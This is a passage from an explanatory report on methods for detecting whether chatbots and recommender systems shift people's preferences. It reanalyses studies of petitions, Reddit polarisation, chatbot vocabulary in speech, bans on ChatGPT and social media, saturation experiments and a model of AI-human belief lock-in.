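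For example, 2,259 people answered in all three waves whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second waves, 257 of them changed their answer. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half, or 129 people, would have kept the new answer in the third wave, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only sign of lasting change.

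Of the 183 survey measures that Kiley and Vaisey tested, 75 showed no evidence of lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5% of people. Confidence in the executive branch and in banks was among the most changeable, which fits Hout's findings. Age made a consistent difference for only 22 measures. Lasting change was more common among younger people for 14 of these and among older people for the other eight. For trust in other people and for placing oneself on a liberal–conservative scale, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

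Four years is a short time to look for slow change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels from five countries, some running for decades, and concluded that adults do change persistently. A model in which each person follows their own gradual trend was the best fit for 297 of 428 measures. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 SD over ten years.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides mostly agree on the facts. Nearly everyone changes a little, so the useful question is how much. For 609 measures from five countries, they divided the lasting variation in answers into differences that existed when the survey began and changes that people made during it. The changes accounted for a median of 9% of that variation, and never more than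 26%. Views of particular leaders and parties were among the most changeable, while views on gender roles and civil liberties were among the least. On more than 80% of the GSS measures, change mattered less among college graduates than among other people.

These results are good evidence that adults seldom move far relative to one another, but weaker evidence against drift that moves everyone together. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their test misses a shift of all answers in one direction, and Edelmann and colleagues' measure would barely detect one. If everyone moved by 0.1 SD over a panel, the movement would make up only about 0.1% of the variation in answers, because people already differ so much from each other. A shift of that size could still overturn a narrow majority.

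### A generation that grows up with AI

If people form many of their views before 30, AI might have its largest influence on those who grow up using it. Downey suggests that young people take the laws around them as a moral starting point, so a practice that was legal in their youth seems less wrong to them. Similarly, someone who has always asked a chatbot about the council might never want a local newspaper. This is a conjecture, but it affects how researchers should treat generational replacement.

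In the recall-vote example, 60% of the new adults were in favour. Suppose 55% would have been in favour if they had grown up without AI. Then AI is responsible for 0.2 × 5 = 1 of the 6 points that came from replacement. Subtracting all 6 points as ordinary generational change would miss that effect, and attributing all 6 to AI would overstate it sixfold.

The right baseline for a new generation is what it would have wanted without AI. The essay *Demographic Metabolism* proposes using standard models of population change to project the effects of cohort replacement. These projections work well for cohorts that researchers have already surveyed, because the main unknown is how many members will die. For a cohort that has not yet reached adulthood, researchers also have to guess its views.

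Researchers could make the guess with a method used by James Davis, who founded the GSS. Growing up in unusual times might have a lasting effect on a cohort's attitudes. Davis estimated the long-term trend in 28 attitudes from Americans who turned 16 between 1917 and 1950, then checked whether later cohorts departed from it. Those who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal than the trend predicted. Researchers could run the same check on people who turned 16 after social media feeds or chatbots became common.

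This test would keep researchers from too readily attributing young Americans' low trust in other people to their feeds. Trust had been falling from one cohort to the next since long before recommenders existed, so only a departure from that decline would be evidence of an effect.

It is too early to apply the test to chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so at the end of 2026 people who turned 16 after its release will be at most 20. They make up about 3% of adults, or roughly 100 people in a survey of 3,000. With so few, the minimum detectable effect on a yes-or-no question is about 14 percentage points, even if the earlier trend is known exactly. For those who turned 16 after 2010, when feeds were spreading, the minimum is about 5 points. Both groups also lived through the pandemic when young, so a departure from the trend would not by itself point to AI.

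### Was there a break after 2022?

A secular trend is a long-run change already under way for other reasons. To separate it from an effect of AI, researchers need a series that starts long before 2022. They can then fit a line that is allowed to bend:

support = starting level + a × years since the start + b × years since 2022 + error

Here b applies only after 2022 and measures how much the yearly change has sped up or slowed down. If support for the audit fell by half a point a year for two decades and reached 50% in 2022, the old trend predicts 48% in 2026. A survey result of 46% would imply that b is −0.5, meaning the decline has doubled in speed. But with 2,000 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around 46% extends about 2.2 points either way, so it includes the forecast of 48%. A longer history makes the forecast more precise but doesn't add any observations after 2022.

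As with the baseline, researchers should pick the date of the break before seeing the data. Otherwise they will often find a break by chance. A good check is to run the same test at dates when nothing relevant happened. If breaks of similar size turn up around 2009 and 2016, one in 2022 is unremarkable.

Even a clear break at ChatGPT's launch would be weak evidence that AI caused it. Russia had invaded Ukraine nine months earlier, inflation in many countries was at its highest in decades, and people were still returning to offices and schools after the pandemic. The war in Gaza began in October 2023. Each of these events could change how much people trust their government or want to restrain it. An age-period-cohort analysis cannot separate AI's effect from theirs, since it combines everything that happened to everyone at the same time into one period effect.

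The survey method also changed. GSS interviews were mostly face to face until the pandemic moved the 2021 survey online, and people may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer. On its *Social Change Reports* page, NORC advises users of the 2024 data to consider how the collection method might affect the estimates.

The shape of a break in a trend gives some evidence of its cause. Few people used chatbots in early 2023, and use then grew for years, so an effect of using them should appear as a gradual bend. A sudden jump when chatbots launched would suggest another cause. Recommender systems spread over more than a decade, so their influence may already be part of the pre-2022 trend and any forecast based on it.

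Comparing people within a cohort helps more. Two people born in 1995 are the same age in every survey and have lived through the same events, so a difference between them cannot come from age, period or cohort alone. Suppose that before 2022, interest in council news in this cohort fell by 1 point a year among people who later took up chatbots and by half a point among those who did not. If those trends had continued, the gap would have widened by 2 points between 2022 and 2026, so only additional widening could be an effect of chatbots. Even the additional widening might have another cause, such as inflation affecting one group more. The comparison also misses ambient exposure, as other comparisons with non-users do.

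It also needs both groups' views from before 2022, which surveys of adults cannot supply for people who were children then. Those people may be the ones AI influences most.

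## What do bans, staggered launches and new AI tools reveal?

ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, which is one reason why it is hard to tell what caused a break in a trend after 2022. But some AI tools reach one country before another, and governments sometimes block a service that people elsewhere keep using. These natural experiments let researchers compare people exposed to a tool with unexposed people who lived through many of the same events. So far, researchers have learned more from them about how people write, speak and get around bans than about what people want.

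### A petition tool that reached Australia late

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. People in the US, Britain and Canada got it on 2 October, after six months of tests on some users, but Australians did not get it until late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the 11 weeks of unequal access to measure what the tool changed. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main analysis uses about 279,000 of these, from the 65 weeks before the tests and the 11 weeks after the launch.

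Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose the typical petition grew from 110 to 170 words in the three countries with the tool, and from 110 to 116 words in Australia. The estimated effect would be 60 − 6 = 54 words. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the countries, along with any change that affected them all equally.

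The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that petitions in all four countries would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can't check this for the weeks after the launch, but they can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. Australia passed that test. New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late, failed it, so Corpus and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

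| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.240 | +0.056 (23%) |
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points (−6.4 to +1.3) |

To measure similarity, the researchers used a language model to convert each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and style. They compared every pair of petitions posted in the same country and week. Two petitions score 1 if their lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common.

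With only one comparison country, anything unusual in Australia could distort the results. Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October, 12 days after the launch elsewhere. If many of them started petitions about it, Australian petitions would have become more alike for reasons unrelated to the tool, and the tool's true effect on similarity would be larger than the estimate. The war in Gaza, which began on 7 October, could have inflated the estimate by prompting similar petitions in the other three countries. But the overall mix of topics barely changed, and most petitions came from the US, so the war is unlikely to explain much. A second analysis that included New Zealand and India gave similar results.

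The estimates also describe only this tool, not AI in general. In the last week of the comparison, an AI-text detector flagged 68% of petitions in the countries with the tool and 28% in Australia. Some of the flagged Australian petitions were probably false alarms, and others may have been written with ChatGPT. The comparison removes any effect that ChatGPT had on petitions in all four countries.

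The tool made petitions better written but no more successful. Independent raters scored 417 petitions and judged those from the period when the tool was available to be better written (by 0.96 SD) and more persuasive (by 0.86 SD). Yet the share that attracted a comment did not improve, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 1.3 percentage points. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked local knowledge, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people who put less work into a petition may have done less to promote it. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

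### New words for the same demands

Petitions can become more similar in wording without any change in what people want, and this could be mistaken for converging demands. Suppose the breakfast reader and her neighbour both want an audit of the council. Without the tool, she would have written "Stop wasting our money" and he would have written "Let us see the accounts". If both use it, they may each publish a petition to "implement transparent financial oversight".

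The vocabulary of petition titles changed in a similar way. Before the tool, the most common verbs were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent, and titles became slightly less concrete.

The evidence shows little change in the demands themselves. The mix of topics was almost the same before and after the launch. The share of petitions about government rose from 37% to 40%, and a reader comparing only before and after might have attributed the rise to AI. When Corpus and colleagues compared the countries, they found no effect of the tool on this share.

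The number of people starting petitions didn't change detectably either. Earlier trends differed too much between countries to use difference-in-differences, so the researchers forecast the number from past patterns and from the countries without the tool. The actual number stayed within the forecast's range. This is surprising under the earlier complaint model, in which making writing easier produces more complaints even if nobody cares more. Perhaps people who open the petition page have already decided to write.

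A fall in demand could also have cancelled out the effect of writing becoming easier. The data can't rule this out, but 11 weeks would be very quick for preference drift.

The share of petitions that named a decision-maker, such as a mayor or minister, fell from 21% to 11%. This might matter for political correction, because a petition addressed to nobody puts less pressure on anyone. However, this before-and-after comparison pools all four countries, so a change to the website's form could explain the drop as easily as the AI tool could.

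Corpus and colleagues also looked at 4,611 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. Among those who gained access to the tool in between, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second petition. But the odds also fell 34% among people who had the tool both times, so gaining access can't be the whole explanation. They fell 17% among people who never had it, although that drop was not statistically significant.

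The researchers attribute the general decline to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A petition can succeed partly through luck, and people whose first attempt went well may be more likely to try again, usually without the same luck.

### Did ChatGPT polarise Reddit?

Regression to the mean may also explain a more striking result. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They concluded that ChatGPT's launch made liberals write more like liberals and conservatives more like conservatives.

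Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its words with those favoured by each side in Congress in 2021. For example, Republicans prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". ChatGPT became available to all Americans at once, which left no group without access to compare against. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences with an earlier year in place of Australia, comparing the three months before and after the launch on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

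By this measure, the launch moved liberal-leaning authors by −0.0030 and conservative-leaning authors by +0.0026. Wang and colleagues say these shifts are enough to push a typical comment on either side into the most extreme 30%.

These figures are differences between two years. A recalculation from the published coefficients gives the change within each year. For liberal-leaning authors,

change in launch year = change in comparison year + reported effect = 0.0029 − 0.0030 = −0.0001

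The table applies the same sum to each group. "Inactive" authors are roughly the 90% who commented least.

| Authors | Change in comparison year | Change in launch year |
|---|---|---|
| All liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 |
| Active | +0.0021 | −0.0001 |
| Inactive | +0.0084 | +0.0002 |
| All conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 |
| Active | −0.0022 | −0.0003 |
| Inactive | −0.0073 | −0.0001 |

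Authors' political leanings hardly changed when ChatGPT arrived, and conservative-leaning authors even became very slightly more liberal. Nearly all of the reported polarisation comes from the comparison with the previous winter, when both sides moved towards the centre.

The way the researchers sorted authors could have produced that earlier movement. They classified authors as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their comments from June to the start of December 2021. This period includes the "before" months of the comparison year, September to November.

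Suppose 1,000 authors with no political leaning each write one comment in November. By chance, 500 of the comments sound liberal and 500 sound conservative. A researcher who sorts the authors by those comments gets one group that looks entirely liberal and another that looks entirely conservative. In December, about half of each group's comments sound liberal, so both groups seem to have moderated sharply, although nobody has changed. The following year, the split stays at about half in both months, so the groups look stable. Subtracting the first year's change from the second year's then makes the groups appear to have polarised.

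Regression to the mean should be strongest among people who wrote little, because an average of a few comments depends more on chance. This fits the table, where the inactive authors moved three to four times as far as the active ones in the comparison year. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the effect was larger among inactive authors because these people used ChatGPT to write. They point out that inactive authors' comments became longer and that a detection program rated them as less likely to be human. But these are also differences between years. Within the launch year, inactive authors' comments changed in length by less than a fifth of a word, and the program rated them as slightly more likely to be human.

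Wang and colleagues chose the earlier year as a comparison because political expression varies with the seasons. Their conclusion would be right if both sides become more moderate every winter and ChatGPT prevented this in 2022. But a seasonal shift should reverse by the next autumn, and the earlier year's shift did not. Just before ChatGPT's launch, liberal-leaning authors were still 0.0043 less liberal than a year earlier, and conservative-leaning authors were 0.0020 less conservative. The seasonal explanation also requires ChatGPT to have almost exactly cancelled a large shift in one group and a small shift in the other.

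Wang and colleagues defend their result mainly with falsification tests. They pretended that ChatGPT had launched three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no polarisation at any of these dates. They also found little sign of a trend in the weeks before the real launch and an immediate change after it. These checks help to rule out the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 and a long-run trend on Reddit as explanations.

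They are less useful against regression to the mean. If the researchers kept the same groups of authors and moved the launch back a year, the winter of 2021–22 would become the launch period. Both sides moderated that winter, so the test would tend to show moderation and pass a check for polarisation. The sudden change doesn't help either, because the sorting period ended on 1 December 2021, almost exactly a year before the launch, so regression to the mean would also begin abruptly in that week.

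A better check would be to sort authors by comments they wrote before September 2021 and repeat the analysis. Until someone does this, regression to the mean is the more likely explanation for most of the reported polarisation.

The finding that comments became less hostile is better supported, because the researchers did not sort people by hostility. Hostility fell in all four groups within the launch year. But the months before the launch included the midterm campaign, so hostility may have fallen because the election was over. A comment's wording is also an imperfect guide to what its author wants, especially if a chatbot may have drafted it.

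### ChatGPT's favourite words in speech

People can't paste a chatbot's text into an unscripted conversation, so speech gives better evidence than writing that AI has influenced the speaker. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people began to say words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". The study used 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous conversation.

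The researchers needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected cases that together follow the same path as the affected one before the event:

synthetic "delve" = w₁ × use of word 1 + w₂ × use of word 2 + …

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer chooses them so that the weighted average matches the use of "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT. The same weights give the forecast for the following months. If the forecast for early 2024 is that "delve" will appear in 1% of episodes and it actually appears in 1.44%, the estimated effect is a 44% increase.

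This method can build a comparison from several cases, so it doesn't need a single case with a parallel trend, which difference-in-differences requires. It assumes that a mixture that matched well for years would have kept matching without the launch, that nobody changed their speech in anticipation, and that the launch did not affect the comparison words. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because ChatGPT might influence all of language. Yakura and colleagues therefore used only comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded close synonyms. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", using "explore" as a comparison would exaggerate the effect.

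In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the launch (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). To see how often chance could produce a gap this large, the researchers repeated the procedure for 100 comparison words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None departed from its synthetic control as sharply as "delve", which gives a p-value of 1 in 101, or about 0.01. The increases in education and business podcasts were smaller (32% and 31%), and there was no increase in sports podcasts.

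The pattern extended beyond one word. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overused most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers also tested 28 earlier dates when nothing relevant had happened and found no similar change. A separate analysis of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube gave the same result for "delve", although many of the speakers probably prepared their words in advance.

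An experiment with 496 people suggests that chatbots can cause such changes. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people (3%) said they had noticed the chatbot's pattern. This is good evidence that AI can influence people without their awareness, which is a premise of the worry about self-concealing drift. However, the experiment showed this only over a few minutes and for a choice that didn't matter to the participants.

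Vocabulary is best seen as a tracer, like dye put in a river to see where the water goes. It shows that something passed from chatbots into ordinary speech, possibly including the speech of people who have never used one. But a podcaster who says "delve" instead of "explore" hasn't changed what they want. Political views are also backed by reasons and loyalties, and opponents argue against them, whereas few people would argue for saying "mug" rather than "cup". Yakura and colleagues leave open whether more consequential ways of thinking spread in the same way.

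The influence did not always last. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen to about 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts, although other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. Later models use "delve" less, and speakers may have begun to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI. If awareness did cause the reversal, people may be able to resist an influence they recognise, but a gradual loss of interest in the council would be much harder to notice than the spread of a particular word.

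The design could still be useful for studying preferences. Because it compares words instead of people, it captures effects on users and non-users alike. Researchers could adapt it to political issues by auditing chatbots to find the issues on which their answers lean most strongly, then testing whether public opinion has moved further on those issues than on others with similar histories. They would still have to rule out other influences that favour the same side, such as newspapers and parties.

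### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Taking a technology away can also reveal its effects. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. The rest of the European Union kept access, so the ban looks like a good opportunity for a difference-in-differences study.

Many Italians seem to have found ways around the ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italy with a "synthetic Italy" built from data on other EU countries. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply on the first working day of the ban. That week, use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, was about 10% higher than expected.

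Kreitmeir and Raschky first reported, from data on about 8,000 programmers, that those in Italy released around 50% less software in the first two working days of the country's ChatGPT ban. A year later, in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they replaced that analysis with one of more than 36,000 programmers. They now found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot and Claude, remained available throughout the ban.

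Neither version measured political attitudes, and the ban would have been a poor test of effects on them. It began only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have used the chatbot for long, and it lasted four weeks. If 1% of past influence faded each week, 96% of any earlier effect would have remained when the ban ended.

A legal ban is also an unreliable measure of exposure. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for ChatGPT's characteristic vocabulary in scientific papers posted online before peer review. They found more of it in papers from countries without legal access, most of them from China, than in papers from countries with access, perhaps because researchers in the countries without access needed more help with English. A study that treated those countries as unexposed would have mistaken the more exposed group for the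 control group.

### Closing a whole platform

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that other people's use of a platform may still affect someone who quits alone. A ban is supposed to make everyone leave at once.

Australia has provided the largest test so far. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42% in a study by eSafety, the country's internet regulator. But more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the ban began. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the regulator found no significant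 change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there is no sign that they switched to chatbots.

A smaller study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents said they had used a fake account, and up to 29% had used someone else's. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

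The over-16s may be a poor comparison group, even though the ban doesn't apply to them. Subtracting their rise would make the ban look more effective than the small fall among 14- and 15-year-olds suggests. But teenagers may normally use social media more as they get older, which would violate the assumption of parallel trends. The ban could also affect 16-year-olds whose younger friends have left a platform.

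Both studies measured use, and neither report mentions political attitudes. Even if researchers had asked about them, the ban has probably removed too little exposure to produce a visible change. Suppose losing an account shifted a child's political interest by 0.1 SD. With ten in every 100 children losing one,

average change = 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 SD

A simple comparison would need about 157,000 children in each group to detect that reliably.

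The closest thing to a result on attitudes comes from interviews in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026). Australian children said that the ban was hardest on those who already had accounts, and some expected later generations to care less. One 12-year-old thought that if nobody had social media, she would no longer feel left out and would realise that "I don't actually need it". Her view resembles that of the students who would prefer that TikTok and Instagram did not exist. But she was predicting how she would feel if a ban worked, which is not evidence that anyone's wants have changed.

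Brazil's suspension of X was more complete but much shorter, lasting a little over five weeks from the end of August 2024. Evidence about its effect on political attitudes is scarce. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025), which tracks users who moved from X to the rival network Bluesky, links the block to only 153 moves, about 0.3% of those in its data. This is evidence about where people went, but not about whether their political preferences changed. The suspension also overlapped with campaigning for local elections, so a simple before-and-after survey could not have separated the two influences.

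Future bans may offer better opportunities. Xinhua reports that Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are moving towards laws like Australia's. If these take effect at different times, researchers could compare teenagers in countries with and without a ban, as Corpus and colleagues did with petitions. Researchers would need to start asking teenagers about their political interest and support for oversight well before the first ban begins, and to record how much teenagers' use falls.

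## What do experiments on individuals leave out?

Most experiments change one person's exposure and leave everyone else's unchanged. A ban that emptied a social media platform, by contrast, would change what a teenager's friends see as well as what the teenager sees. Reading the results of individual experiments as the effect of AI on a population requires assuming that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. An effect that violates this assumption is called a spillover.

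Experiments on individuals usually assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. This is reasonable for a headache pill, but Parikh and colleagues argue that it fails for AI, because algorithms arrange shared environments in response to what everyone does. They add that a chatbot adapts to its user, so people assigned to "use a chatbot every day" all receive somewhat different treatments, and a trial measures only their average effect.

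### How influence spreads

Suppose a researcher pays the breakfast reader to give up her feed for a month. The feed still influences her through her neighbours and her newspaper, much as people in the 2020 experiments still saw posts from friends whose feeds used the usual algorithm. Councillors who notice that residents have stopped asking about the accounts may also stop publishing them, which would leave her with less to read whether or not she uses a feed.

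Recommenders and chatbots also spread influence between people who never meet. A recommender learns from everyone's clicks, so one user's taste for football can affect what it offers a stranger. A developer may retrain a chatbot on millions of conversations and then give every user the new version. Parikh and colleagues point out that a single such update can change what millions of people are exposed to, wherever they live.

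All these influences reach both groups of a trial, so they cancel out when the researcher compares the groups.

A simple model shows how much this can hide:

outcome = b × own exposure + g × share of the population exposed

Suppose the outcome is a loss of interest in council news, and own exposure is 1 for someone who uses the feed and 0 for someone who doesn't. Suppose also that b is 0.01 SD and g is 0.05 SD, so most of the feed's influence comes from other people's use.

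| Share of the town using the feed | Loss among users | Loss among non-users | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 SD | 0.01 SD | 0.01 SD |
| 80% | 0.05 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.01 SD |
| 100% | 0.06 SD | – | – |

A trial that randomises individuals finds an effect of 0.01 SD, however many people use the feed. But a town where everyone uses it has lost 0.06 SD compared with a town where nobody does. A larger trial would only make the 0.01 SD estimate more precise.

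The effect that the trial misses can also work in the opposite direction. If many residents lose interest, the councillors may grow careless, and the resulting scandals could revive interest across the whole town. If g were −0.03 SD, universal use would produce 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02 SD, a small gain in interest, even though the trial showed a loss. A small effect in a trial on individuals therefore doesn't prove a large effect on society, because the trial can't determine g or even its sign.

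The model is also too simple in assuming that using the feed has the same effect on someone whether few or many others use it, which is doubtful for a product that people use partly to keep up with each other.

### Randomising whole communities

The most direct way to measure b and g together is to randomise towns instead of people. Everyone in half the towns gets the feed and nobody in the other half does, so the difference between the two groups' averages is the full 0.06 SD.

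A saturation design can also separate the two effects. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, describe it as a randomisation in two stages. Researchers first draw the share of each community that will receive the treatment, and then draw the individuals. In the table above, the gap between users and non-users within a town gives b. Non-users in the 80% towns have lost 0.03 SD more than non-users in the 20% towns, although none of them has the feed. Dividing by the difference in shares gives

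g = 0.03 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.05 SD

Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, note that this family of designs includes two familiar special cases: treating everyone in some towns, and treating the same share of every town. They show that without spillovers, one of these two is always the best choice. Intermediate designs are therefore worth using only because spillovers may exist.

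They are expensive. People in the same town resemble each other, because they share a council and a newspaper, so 200 answers from one town contain less information than 200 answers from all over the country. If n is the number of people in each group, m the number surveyed per town, and c the share of the variation in answers that lies between towns, then

standard error in SD = √(2 × (1 + (m − 1) × c) ÷ n)

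If a trial randomises 100 towns with 200 participants in each, and c is just 2%, the standard error is 0.032 SD and the minimum detectable effect is 0.088 SD. Randomising the same 20,000 people individually would lower the minimum detectable effect to 0.040 SD. The town trial measures the right quantity, but it would detect the full effect of 0.06 SD less than half the time.

Surveying more residents per town hardly helps, because the number of towns limits how small an effect the trial can detect. Even with answers from every adult in the 100 towns, the minimum detectable effect would stay at about 0.08 SD. With 200 people surveyed per town, detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would take about 217 towns, and detecting the 0.03 SD spillover on non-users would take about 870. Baird and colleagues prove more generally that a design loses power to detect average effects as it gets better at identifying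 spillovers. Surveying residents before the trial would reduce all these numbers by letting researchers adjust for lasting differences between towns.

Researchers who can't randomise may compare regions that received a system at different times, as in the study of Change.org's petition tool. This captures spillovers within each region, but researchers rarely have many regions to compare. If regions differ as much as the towns above, comparing five that have the system with five that don't gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.25 SD, no matter how many people answer.

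All these designs assume that influence stays inside the community. Online it often doesn't, since a resident's friends may live anywhere and national newspapers reach every town. If half of g comes through national channels, randomising towns recovers 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035 SD and misses the other 0.025 SD. If the spillover comes from one chatbot that everybody shares, it reaches the control towns too.

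### Facebook adverts in Mexico

One saturation experiment did measure something close to the demand for political correction. In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) studied Facebook adverts that told millions of Mexicans how their municipal governments had spent public money. According to J-PAL's *Impacts of Nonpartisan Political Information on Electoral Accountability in Mexico*, a non-partisan organisation produced the adverts, which were 26-second videos based on public audits. The researchers chose 128 municipalities with elections in 2018 and varied the share of the electorate that the campaign targeted.

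IAST's *Can Facebook help to keep politicians in check?* reports that when audits had found the least wrongdoing, the governing party's vote share rose by 6 to 7 percentage points in the precincts that a Facebook campaign targeted. The effect was larger in municipalities where the campaign targeted 80% of voters than in those where it targeted 20%, and in the 80% municipalities it also extended to untargeted precincts. The researchers attribute this to voters influencing each other through social networks, and found little sign that politicians or other media were responsible.

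In 2020, by contrast, removing political adverts from individual Americans' feeds had no detectable effect. We can't attribute the whole difference to saturation, because the Mexican adverts gave voters new facts about their own mayor's administration, while many of the American ones asked supporters for money. Comparing 80% and 20% saturation within Mexico gives better evidence, because the adverts had the same content.

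The result probably reflects new beliefs about which parties were honest more than a new wish for honesty, and the campaign used adverts, not a recommender. But the result shows that spillovers in politics can be large enough to measure. Votes are a convenient outcome for such designs because officials already count them in every precinct.

### Wanting a product because others have it

Other people's behaviour can change what someone wants from a platform, even when it doesn't change her political opinions. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) gives the example of going to a party because your friends will be there and staying away would look rude, even though you would be relieved if the host cancelled. An observer who sees you arrive would conclude that you like parties.

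Many students feel this way about TikTok and Instagram. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) give the figures in *Product market traps in social media*. In an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, they used the random-price method to ask what four weeks without a platform was worth in several situations.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
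| The user leaves and other participants on campus are asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus leave together, valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| The same, valued by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to quit while others stay, but would pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit. Together, these averages imply that being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than nobody on campus having it. The harm of being left out is therefore large enough to explain the whole $55. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok.

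Bursztyn and colleagues told participants that the joint deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at their university took part. Participants in the Instagram survey thought this had about a 45% chance of happening, on average, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence. This suggests that the low valuations didn't arise just because some participants may have treated the question as hypothetical. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where being left out should matter little. People valued those apps positively even when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of technology companies or a quirk of the questions is unlikely to explain the result.

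The exact amounts are less certain than the change of sign. In a national survey, Sunstein found that the median Facebook user would pay only $5 a month to use the site but would demand $99 to give it up. People evidently answer questions about paying and being paid very differently, so adding $55 to $24 combines two different measures. The share of users in a trap is also uncertain. While 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The gap for TikTok may arise because some people would like a month's break together but would not want the app gone for good.

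People can use a product more, and even demand more money to stop, while increasingly wishing that it did not exist. In the experiment, the price people demand and their wish that the product did not exist are both sincere preferences, so a researcher who tracks demand for a platform to detect drift should ask about both.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Shared chatbots could create a different collective effect, in which people and a model keep learning from each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could lock a population into a false belief. An experiment on individuals could not detect this effect, because removing a few people from the loop would not change the model or its other users.

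In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI model all try to estimate the same unknown number, such as how much the council wastes. At every step, each of them gets a new, imperfect measurement. The people don't talk to each other, but they report their current beliefs to the AI model, which combines these beliefs and sends the result back to everyone.

The residents and the chatbot both count the same evidence twice. The resident who reads the chatbot's answer at breakfast treats it as independent confirmation, although it partly consists of what she and the other residents told the chatbot. She becomes more confident and reports her stronger belief, which the chatbot then treats as new information.

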